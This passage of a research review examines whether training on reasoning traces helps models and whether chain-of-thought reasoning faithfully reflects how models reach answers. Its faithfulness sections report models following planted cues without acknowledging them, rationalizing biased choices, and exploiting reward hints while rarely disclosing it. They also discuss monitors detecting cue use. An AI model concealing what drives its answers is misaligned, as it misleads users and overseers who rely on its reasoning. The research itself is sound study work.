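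They then trained several models on 100,000 traces of each kind. The trained-writer version beat the instructions to hide the answer by up to 10 points or so. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Traces used for training | Hard user questions (ArenaHard) | Long conversations (MultiChallenge) | Competition math (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | Not given | 70.0 |
| Explain the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
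| Don't hint, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Every kind of training made the model much worse at competition math, and the best traces recovered less than a third of the drop. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to both the answer-conditioned style of the traces and the lack of difficult mathematics in the training questions. They don't report a math score for a model trained on the same questions with traces written without the answer, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

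They did make that comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 examples. Training on traces written without the answer gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for plain explanations of the answer and 48.2 for outlined traces, or 55.1 with the trained writer. On these open-ended questions, showing the writer the answer lowered the score only slightly, and a good outline raised it by more than that. Weaker anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, since the outlined traces also beat traces that had no answer to be anchored to. The instructions to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring yet slightly improved the ArenaHard score, which supports the same conclusion.

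The outline may simply produce better-organized text for a student to imitate. Peng and colleagues measured the student's benchmark scores and the answer's influence on the writer, but they didn't edit the student's traces to see whether its answers changed.

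## Training comparisons that change only the reasoning text

Peng and colleagues compared different kinds of trace by training one model on each kind and testing the results. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with X-rays, driving scenes and arithmetic, using real records, invented traces, scrambled traces or no traces. When the base model, the questions and the training settings stay the same, a difference in accuracy larger than chance would explain must come from the text, but it is harder to tell what in the text caused it.

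### Speech, reports and GPT 5.2's traces

Sharma and colleagues ran the most direct test of reports and narrations as training text. They fine-tuned four copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the same X-rays from CheXpert Plus with identical settings, changing only the text each copy was trained to imitate. The first copy was trained on the radiologists' think-aloud records in CheXthought, the second on the original reports, the third on traces that GPT 5.2 wrote for the same images, and the fourth on the think-aloud records plus the radiologists' cursor coordinates. They then tested each copy on 300 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 300 from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal.

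| Training text | Accuracy (95% interval) | F1 (95% interval) | Accuracy on NIH | Accuracy on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud records with marked regions | 62.7% (59–66) | 59.3% (55–64) | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| Think-aloud records | 52.3% (48–56) | 50.7% (46–55) | 64.3% | 40.3% |
| Reports | 50.5% (46–55) | 51.1% (47–55) | 57.7% | 43.3% |
| None (the base model) | 40.3% (36–44) | 6.8% (4–10) | 51.0% | 29.7% |
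| GPT 5.2 traces | 25.0% (22–28) | 18.5% (14–23) | 28.3% | 21.7% |

The F1 column is more informative than the accuracy column because a model that called every X-ray normal would score 50% on accuracy and 0 on F1. The base model tended to call images normal, getting 76.3% of the normal ones right and 4.3% of the abnormal ones.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that training on chains of thought improves classification compared with training on reports. Their figures for the think-aloud records alone hardly support this. The intervals for the two versions overlap almost completely, and F1 is slightly higher for reports. Training on speech did better on the NIH test set (64.3% against 57.7%), but training on reports did better on MIMIC (43.3% against 40.3%). Results for single findings vary even more. The report-trained version detected 80% of the pneumonia cases in MIMIC and 20% of those in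 NIH, though each figure is based on only about 25 images.

The near-tie doesn't clearly support Fan and colleagues' view that reports already document reasoning, because the report-trained version doesn't write a chain of thought. Sharma and colleagues left it out of their ratings of reasoning for that reason. A simpler explanation is that the speech and the reports both name the abnormalities in each image, so both work as labels. The base model did badly mainly because it rarely named any. After training, accuracy on abnormal images rose to 49.0% with speech and 51.7% with reports, while accuracy on normal images fell to 55.7% and 49.3%. Labels alone might have done as much, but Sharma and colleagues didn't train a version on them. The speech also wasn't independent of the reports, because the radiologists could consult the original reports while recording.

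Training on GPT 5.2's traces made the model worse than no training. Yet when radiologists rated a sample of GPT 5.2's reasoning without knowing its source, they gave it 4.14 out of 5, compared with 4.81 for the human records. It scored lowest (3.79) on locating findings in the image. The model trained on its traces often reported abnormalities, but usually the wrong ones, and got only 33.0% of normal images and 17.0% of abnormal ones right. Reasoning that reads well can evidently be poor training material, probably because it describes the images wrongly.

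The radiologists also rated the trained models' traces. The version trained on speech scored higher for causal support, meaning how well the reasoning backs up the final findings, on the dataset where it got fewer answers right. It scored 4.73 out of 5 on MIMIC, where 40.3% of its answers were right, and 4.36 on NIH, where 64.3% were right. Some of this may reflect disagreement about the right answers, since the radiologists also found few invented findings in traces that were marked wrong under the answer key.

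### Marked regions without matching attention

Adding the cursor coordinates raised accuracy by 10.4 points, far more than replacing reports with speech did. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the model also relied more on the areas radiologists marked. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which parts of an image most influenced an output, to map these parts in 300 new X-rays. The average correlation between the maps and the radiologists' marks was 0.083 without the coordinates and −0.004 with them. Adding the coordinates raised the correlation for consolidation and collapsed lung tissue but lowered it for five other findings, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

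Grad-CAM gives only a rough picture of what a model uses, and both versions usually stopped reporting a finding when the researchers blacked out its region. Still, the accuracy figures also suggest that the model didn't improve mainly by looking more precisely at the right regions. About four-fifths of the improvement came from the normal MIMIC images, on which accuracy rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. On NIH the coordinates added only 2 points overall. Their main effect was to stop the model reporting abnormalities in one hospital's normal X-rays, which would have been hard to predict from the form of the training data.

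### Mined traces, answers and rewards

Fan and colleagues trained several versions of ChestX-Reasoner to find out which parts of their method mattered. They report accuracy and a reasoning score, which is the average of the factuality, completeness and effectiveness scores described earlier.

With an outcome reward alone, the base model reached 47.1% accuracy and a reasoning score of 0.343. A version that instead imitated the mined traces reached 56.6% and 0.423. Adding the answer-only questions, which contain no reasoning, produced the larger accuracy gain, a further 19.9% (to about 68% if the increase is relative), but raised the reasoning score by only 5%.

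Fan and colleagues say that training a model to imitate only the answers makes it overfit to patterns in them and lose the ability to reason. Their ablation doesn't include such a model, so we can't tell how much the mined traces added to what the answers taught. The answer-only set is also much larger than the trace set, so the comparison between traces and traces plus answers changes the amount of data as well as the kind of text.

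Adding the process reward raised the reasoning score by 2.5%, from 0.512 to 0.525. That is weak support for Fan and colleagues' claim that process supervision is essential for reasoning ability. The process reward is the factuality score, which also makes up a third of the reasoning score, so training optimized part of the measure they used to evaluate the model. They report that accuracy improved too.

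Other results in the same paper suggest that X-ray questions often don't need the written steps. CheXagent, an earlier model, scored close to zero on reasoning but came within about 3% of ChestX-Reasoner's accuracy, though it had trained on about seven times as many examples. ChestX-Reasoner answered 80.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while its traces covered only 24% of the observations in the mined traces. On questions about combinations of diseases, it covered 52% and answered 78.5% correctly. The missing observations may have been padding that the model was right to leave out.

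*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) examined what an outcome reward does after imitation. Gemini 2.5 wrote 2,000 traces after being given the true labels and told to reason as if it were working independently. A small medical model imitated these traces and then trained on 1,000 more X-rays with a reward for matching the labels. The reward stage raised its score on the CheXpert test images by 23% but lowered it on the NIH images by 19%, so whether the training appears to work can depend on which hospital's images are used for testing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model learned features from the traces that hold across hospitals, then lost them as the reward improved its CheXpert score. Software extracted the labels for both test sets from radiologists' reports, so the model may instead have learned one hospital's reporting habits.

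### Driving models that plan without traces

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, included a version without traces, which the X-ray studies lack. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 driving scenes. For each scene, they gave GPT-4.1 the camera images, a structured list of what was around the car, and the path the human driver then took, and asked it to explain that path. The traces are therefore answer-conditioned. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of them and sent back only two.

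Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several versions of the collection, leaving out the traces, the images or the text inputs (the car's current and recent motion and the route). The table shows scores out of 100 for plans covering three seconds. The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its plans.

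| Camera images | Trace | Text inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Yes | No | All | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No | No | All | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No recent motion | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Leaving out either the traces or the cameras made no difference. The pattern was the same with a second base model. Rewarding the model for accurate paths after imitation training didn't help either (92.3 and 91.7).

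The blind model's score weakens the case for traces, but it also makes this a weaker test of whether they help. A car's motion usually changes little over three seconds, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent motion. If seeing the road doesn't raise the score, reasoning about the road is unlikely to. Traces had the most room to help when the model had no text inputs, but Song and colleagues didn't fine-tune a version without both text inputs and traces. We therefore don't know whether the score of 54.6 would have been lower without traces.

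Song and colleagues go further and propose that the trace is a by-product that doesn't affect the plan. Equal scores can't establish this, because one model may depend on its traces even if another does just as well without any. So they also replaced the driving decision in each of the trained model's traces with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model continue. The scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion in the text input. The planned turn switched direction, but in every case they inspected, the trace still contained reasoning for the original direction. These tests are much better evidence than the matching scores, although average scores could hide changes in some individual plans.

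### Tasks that gain from explanations

Results from text-only tasks help explain why traces seem to matter so little here. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with an explanation before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. With explanations, accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four mathematics tasks and also rose on two sets of science questions. The other 12 tasks included judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases, and the model did worse on 11 of them.

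Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty. The gains were larger on tasks where Llama 2 did badly after training on answers alone and where it wrote longer explanations before any training. Some tasks still got worse when stronger models wrote the explanations and when the researchers trained other base models. The link to difficulty fits the earlier argument that training favors using a trace when the model can't reach the answer without one. Recognizing an enlarged heart is probably closer to judging sentiment than to doing arithmetic, at least for a model that has seen a million labeled X-rays.

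Training with explanations also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had each model answer ten times and took the share of matching answers as its confidence. On five tasks where explanations helped most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with explanations. A model that answers directly tends to repeat the same answer whether it is right or wrong. The answers varied more when the models wrote ten different explanations, which is weak evidence that the answers to these problems depended on the explanations.

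### Training on the wrong traces

Another way to test whether the content of traces matters is to damage it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial school arithmetic, in which software can check every step. In a typical problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, and so on, and the model must work out how many organs the marsh contains. The numbers wrap around after 22, as hours do after 12. The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones.

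In one version, each problem came with the trace of an unrelated problem. In others, the trace began with the right words and numbers in random order, then continued in intact sentences.

| Traces used for training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
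| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasize that models trained on unrelated traces got 82% of the familiar problems right. But models trained without traces got 88%, so the unrelated traces slightly lowered accuracy. Most of the 82% came from short problems that need no written working. On longer problems, the models trained on unrelated traces did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which scores about 15%.

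A model trained on traces with 30% of their sentences scrambled was three times as accurate on 15-operation problems as a model trained without traces, although none of the traces it produced passed the check. A trace can therefore be useful without being a valid derivation. These traces still had meaningful content, because the scrambled block contained the relevant names and values and the intact sentences after it led towards the answer.

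Even the models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On the longest problems, 750 of 2,376 correct answers came with an invalid trace. About half of those traces had proper grammar and arithmetic, so a reader who checked them without looking at the problem would have accepted them. The software rejected them only when it compared them with the problem, for instance because a step used the wrong quantity.

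Puduppully and colleagues also tested the models' habit of calculating only the quantities a question needs, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. Normally, 99.9% of the models' traces for 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary calculations. This fell to 40.2% after training on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, so the apparent planning depended a good deal on the training text. Likewise, an X-ray model that goes through the airways, lungs, heart and bones in order may be repeating the order of its training traces, regardless of how it processes the image.

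Valmeekam got a different result with mazes. The correct traces were logs of each square a standard search algorithm considered, in order. Models trained on these logs clearly outperformed models trained on solutions alone. Models trained on logs from unrelated mazes did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Unrelated traces apparently helped with mazes but not with arithmetic, and the tasks differ in too many ways to say why. One difference is that a maze solution is itself a long list of moves, which gives the model room to compute as it writes the answer, while the arithmetic answer is a single number. Later training that rewarded correct solutions made the maze models more accurate but did not make their logs consistently more valid.

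Pretrained models, which are closer to those that developers use, have given mixed results. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on question answering with correct answers and incorrect traces, and the models still answered well. A statistical test found no significant link between a correct trace and a correct answer, which does not rule one out. In a further check, incorrect traces did lower a larger model's accuracy. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as thoughts, cites Dualformer, a model whose developers improved its accuracy by randomly deleting steps from its search logs. *Position* and its companion experiments come from the same research group as the maze and arithmetic studies.

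*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces ending in wrong answers can be better training material than human-written traces. The paper's explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the student model would write, and that many steps in a failed attempt are still correct. In CheXthought, by contrast, GPT 5.2's traces did far worse than radiologists' speech. The two results are compatible if the student model learns mostly from individual correct steps, because a trace that misdescribes an X-ray has few correct steps.

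*Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) points out that a model trained on medical reports can learn to infer a diagnosis from the descriptions that precede it. The developers shuffled the text during training to prevent this, because they worried that the model would rely too much on its own text. If that text is wrong about the image, a diagnosis that follows from it will also be wrong.

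### Explanations written after the answer

An older experiment shows most clearly why better accuracy isn't evidence that a model uses its explanations. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained models of up to 774 million parameters on explanations that people had written for known answers. The models had to give the answer before the explanation, so when they were in use, their answers couldn't depend on explanations they hadn't written yet.

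The explanations still affected accuracy. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The data contain spurious cues, such as the word "sleeping", which appears unusually often in contradictions. After training on 1,000 examples, the model BART-large was right 84.6% of the time, and 73.8% of the time on a set of examples where such cues mislead. Adding explanations raised these figures by 1.1 and 2.0 points. Adding the same explanations shuffled, so that each accompanied the wrong example, lowered the same figures by 0.6 and 2.5 points. The content of the explanations therefore affected what the model learned, although it couldn't have guided any of the answers.

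The benefit was mostly limited to small training sets. With more examples, explanations often made models rely more on the spurious cues, though this effect was weaker in larger models. The kind of explanation also mattered. On a set of everyday questions, explanations of why the right option was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Ross and colleagues ruled out length as the cause by shortening the longer explanations.

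Developers can use accuracy comparisons to learn which text to train on, whether its content affects learning, and whether a model needs traces to reach a given score. These comparisons can't establish faithfulness, because text can improve a model during training without influencing its answers afterwards. Equal accuracy doesn't establish it either, since two models with the same accuracy can use their traces differently, as can two models with the same loss. Faithfulness concerns how a single model reaches its answer, which a comparison between models doesn't measure, so establishing it takes an intervention test like Song and colleagues'.

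## Tests of whether language models use the reasoning they write

Most intervention tests so far have used text-only models and multiple-choice questions. In some, researchers add a cue that sways the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, which tests whether the model discloses the influence. In others, they edit the trace and check whether the answer changes, which tests whether the answer depends on the written steps. A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

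### Adding a cue to the question

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists cues such as the sentence "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C" and fake grading code that accepts only C. Experimenters make the cue point to a wrong option and ask each question with and without it. They then count how many traces acknowledge the cue among the cases where the model switched to the suggested option.

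*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps, arrived at a cosine of 0.8, connected this with 4/5, and concluded that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal processing found that the hint had produced the answer and the written steps had contributed little.

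*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the cue in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies, so a user who sees only the reply would usually not learn of the cue.

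Young extended *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen, Benton and colleagues reported acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young used the same six kinds of cue, but such rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three automatic methods of identifying acknowledgments to the same 10,276 traces, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A single rate is therefore not very informative unless the same study measured other models in the same way.

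The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study never mentioned the order of the stockings. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the question can't affect the answer only through the trace, because the cue changed the answer while the traces cited roughly the same things.

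Models can also pick up cues less directly, from a user's files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models on contested topics, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Either the user's message or a software tool's output revealed a preference, for instance that the user was liberal, through a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted those whose traces stated an intention to adapt to it.

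In every model, this share was lower for tool output than for user messages, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The difference between user messages and tool output ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue, but the cue still may not have influenced every answer they counted. Each topic has two sides, and 43% to 58% of the answers matched the cue, close to the rate expected from picking sides at random.

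### Influences that nobody planted

Unfaithful reasoning can also be found in answers to ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of yes-or-no questions where exactly one correct answer is "yes". In one pair, the first question asks whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second asks the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200, and in the printed trace it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. It wrongly answered "no" to the second question 126 times out of 200, and in that printed trace it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

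Arcuschin and colleagues counted a question and its reversed version as an unfaithful pair if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, this flagged 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test misses rationalization that is consistent across both versions, so the low figures don't show that nearly all the other traces were faithful. The researchers acknowledge that reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls. However, they found that the model's internal state partly encoded the lean before the reasoning began, which favors rationalization as the explanation.

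In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured which details of a question changed a model's answer and compared them with the details its explanations cited. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

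They define the effect of a detail $C$ on the answer $Y$ to question $x$ as

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{c'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big).$$

The sum runs over the $n$ ways of changing the detail from $c$ to some other value $c'$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones. In the nursing example, the probabilities go from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, which gives an effect of about 0.42. None of the explanations cite gender, so its citation rate is 0. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates, so a model that cites details in proportion to their effects scores 1.

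On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions (Claude's interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59). One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, calls herself fat and refuses food. The table shows Claude's results when the experimenters removed each detail.

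| Detail | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would find relevant and accurate facts but would misunderstand what had most influenced the choice.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Experimenters can test whether an answer depends on the trace by stopping the trace partway and asking for the answer. Lanham and colleagues show a trace for the sum 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34. The model adds the numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then adds these to get 492. If it still answers 492 when the experimenters delete the four partial sums, it must be able to add the numbers without writing those sums down.

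They ran this test and the one that inserts a mistake, as in the television problem, on eight sets of questions, five of which are in the table. The last two columns average the results of edits at different points in the trace and range from 0 (no edit changed the answer) to 1 (every edit did).

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of cutting the trace | Effect of a mistake |
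|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

So the same model relied heavily on its traces in algebra and hardly at all in easy science. Accuracy was a poor measure of this reliance. In logic, traces raised the score by only one point but often changed the answers, presumably from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In a separate test, rewording the traces barely changed accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in particular phrases.

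A low score on easy questions is partly inevitable. A model that is right 96% of the time with and without a trace can change at most 8% of its answers, however it uses the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) re-tests the measure on other models, and its title refers to this concern.

The mistake test is ambiguous in a different way, because a model may notice the mistake and still keep its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step without comment. The model hadn't ignored the mistake, but a reader who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer.

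Newer experiments have also found that models' answers on easy tasks depend only weakly on the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 short texts were positive or negative, and found that only about 14% of its reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. When the prompt asked the model to explain why each step was needed, it wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share of necessary steps rose by only about one percentage point.

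*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks in models' internal states for answers they have already settled on, and tries to change those answers by altering the states. In one model trained to reason at length, the researchers could partly predict the final answer from the internal state but could rarely change it. The paper argues that rationalizing can be efficient, because a model that is already confident gains little from working out the answer again, and may do better to keep its first answer than to follow a trace that contains an error.

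The editing tests also don't all measure the same thing. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), training models to do better on the cutting test raised their score on it by about 0.03 but slightly lowered their score on the mistake test.

### Tasks that are too hard without written steps

Lanham and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by giving models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. A trace changed the answer more often on longer sums and less often in larger models. On seven of the eight sets of ordinary questions, a trace changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. This is probably because the larger model could answer more questions without a trace.

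The effect of size may not hold for newer models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their reasoning steps more, regardless of post-training. Both results could be right, since a larger model may need the steps less often but follow them more closely when it has them.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, bases its defense of reasoning traces largely on how difficult the cues are. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it points out that a model can understand the usual cues at once, so it doesn't need to write about them. METR therefore made cues that require some reasoning. One is a software update note that gives the expected answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

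METR attached such cues to math problems that the models had failed all ten times they tried. Since the answers were whole numbers that a model was unlikely to guess, a correct answer meant that it had used the cue. METR also measured how well each model could decipher each cue without writing a reasoning trace. For the cues that a model couldn't decipher this way, METR examined 21,272 traces and found only three that plausibly neither showed the model deciphering the cue nor mentioned it.

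That result depends on a fairly generous definition of faithfulness. Suppose the cue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A trace that calculates 23 from this expression counts as faithful even if it falsely attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream. When METR required the trace to mention the cue, models often failed even on complex cues.

METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a cue. The reader was OpenAI's o3, which was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the cue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that relied on a cue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on cues that were easy enough to use without a trace. The hard problems probably helped, because it is easy to notice when a model suddenly produces the answer to a problem it can't solve. The models also usually ignored the cues until METR wrote an unusual prompt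 to change that, and the prompt may have made them mention the cues more often.

Emmons and colleagues argued for a similar view the same year in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. These results fit the earlier argument that training favors using a trace when a model can't reach the answer without one. They support trusting a trace for the steps the model had to write down, but not for its explanation of why the model took them.

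### Whether leaving out a cue makes a trace unfaithful

Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it is sound, affects the answer, and discloses every relevant cause, though not every internal calculation. A trace that leaves out a decisive cue is therefore unfaithful. They worry about misplaced trust, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to understand the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

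Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that such a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a model. They ran other tests on traces in which three small models had followed a cue without mentioning it. In one test, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting. The answers therefore depended on some of these traces, even though the cue test had labeled them all unfaithful.

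They also sampled each model's reasoning many times. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 traces acknowledged it was nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. More samples hardly helped with less obvious cues, such as black squares beside an option. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with the professor cue as a sign that the models had more to report than fitted into one trace. But a model that mentions the cue at random in 13% of its traces would also mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time ($1 - 0.87^{16}$), and a user normally sees only one trace.

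Their best argument separates two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the suggested option given question $x$ and trace $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the cue and the trace it leads to. Averaged over questions, the effects are

$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing the suggested option. If adding the cue but keeping the old trace raises that chance to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If leaving out the cue but supplying the trace written with it raises the chance from 10% to 60%, the indirect effect is 50 points. With the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every small model and on every set of questions, although the traces never mentioned the professor.

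These traces evidently affected the answer. However, a trace often states its conclusion before it ends, and the model may just copy the answer from a line such as "so the answer is C". An indirect effect shows that the answer depends on the text, but not that it depends on the reasoning.

The objection is therefore right about what the cue test measures. A model can use a trace to reach its answer even when the trace leaves out a cue. But the omission matters to anyone who relies on the trace to find the cause of an error. Suppose a hospital wants to know why a model diagnosed a collapsed lung. If the model's main reason was a chest tube that the trace never mentions, calling the trace incomplete doesn't help the hospital much.

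### Imitation compared with outcome rewards

Developers who train models on reports and narrations want to know whether imitating them makes a model's answer depend on the reasoning it writes. In the most relevant comparison, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer before and after they wrote out their reasoning, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions where written reasoning adds little accuracy.

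| Type of model | How developers trained it to reason | Answers that changed after the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | Imitation of a stronger model's traces | 65% |
| Reasoning | Reinforcement learning | 24% |
| Instruction-tuned | No special training in long reasoning | 25% |

The distilled models often corrected a wrong first answer, so imitation can produce a model that relies on its traces. But they started out less certain, perhaps because they had little practice at answering directly. Instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled models' final accuracy while changing their answers far less often.

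The training text also differed from a radiology report because the distilled models imitated DeepSeek-R1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write its traces before its answers. Unlike most of the traces that developers make from reports and recorded drives, those traces came from a model that had to work without the answer.

Relying on a trace didn't make the distilled models more likely to acknowledge cues. In two of them, traces that never mentioned a cue still moved the model towards the answer the cue suggested. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, some traces acknowledged the cue but barely changed the model's confidence in an answer it already favored. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that a trace can influence an answer or explain it honestly without doing both.

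There is some evidence that outcome rewards encourage disclosure. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, found that reasoning models mention cues much more often than other models do, and suggested that rule-based rewards are the cause. But according to Young, Chen and colleagues found that outcome rewards brought only modest gains, which then leveled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit a hint for reward, the models disclosed this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

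Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the training method because the models differ in many other ways, so it is better to measure the same model before and after training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used supervised examples to teach two models to predict whether an added phrase would change their answer. The correlation between prediction and effect rose from near zero to above 0.66, but the models still rarely mentioned the phrase when they explained themselves. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate disclosure changed their explanations. Because the supervised examples contained yes-or-no labels rather than reasoning traces, the result shows only that a model can learn what influences it without learning to report it.

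The medical experiment in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, described earlier, also measured a model before and after imitation training. The model's final choice became less settled at the start of the trace, which suggests it depended more on the rest. Like the distilled models, this model had learned from step-by-step reasoning. Neither result covers a model that learned from text written to fit a known answer.

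### From text puzzles to images

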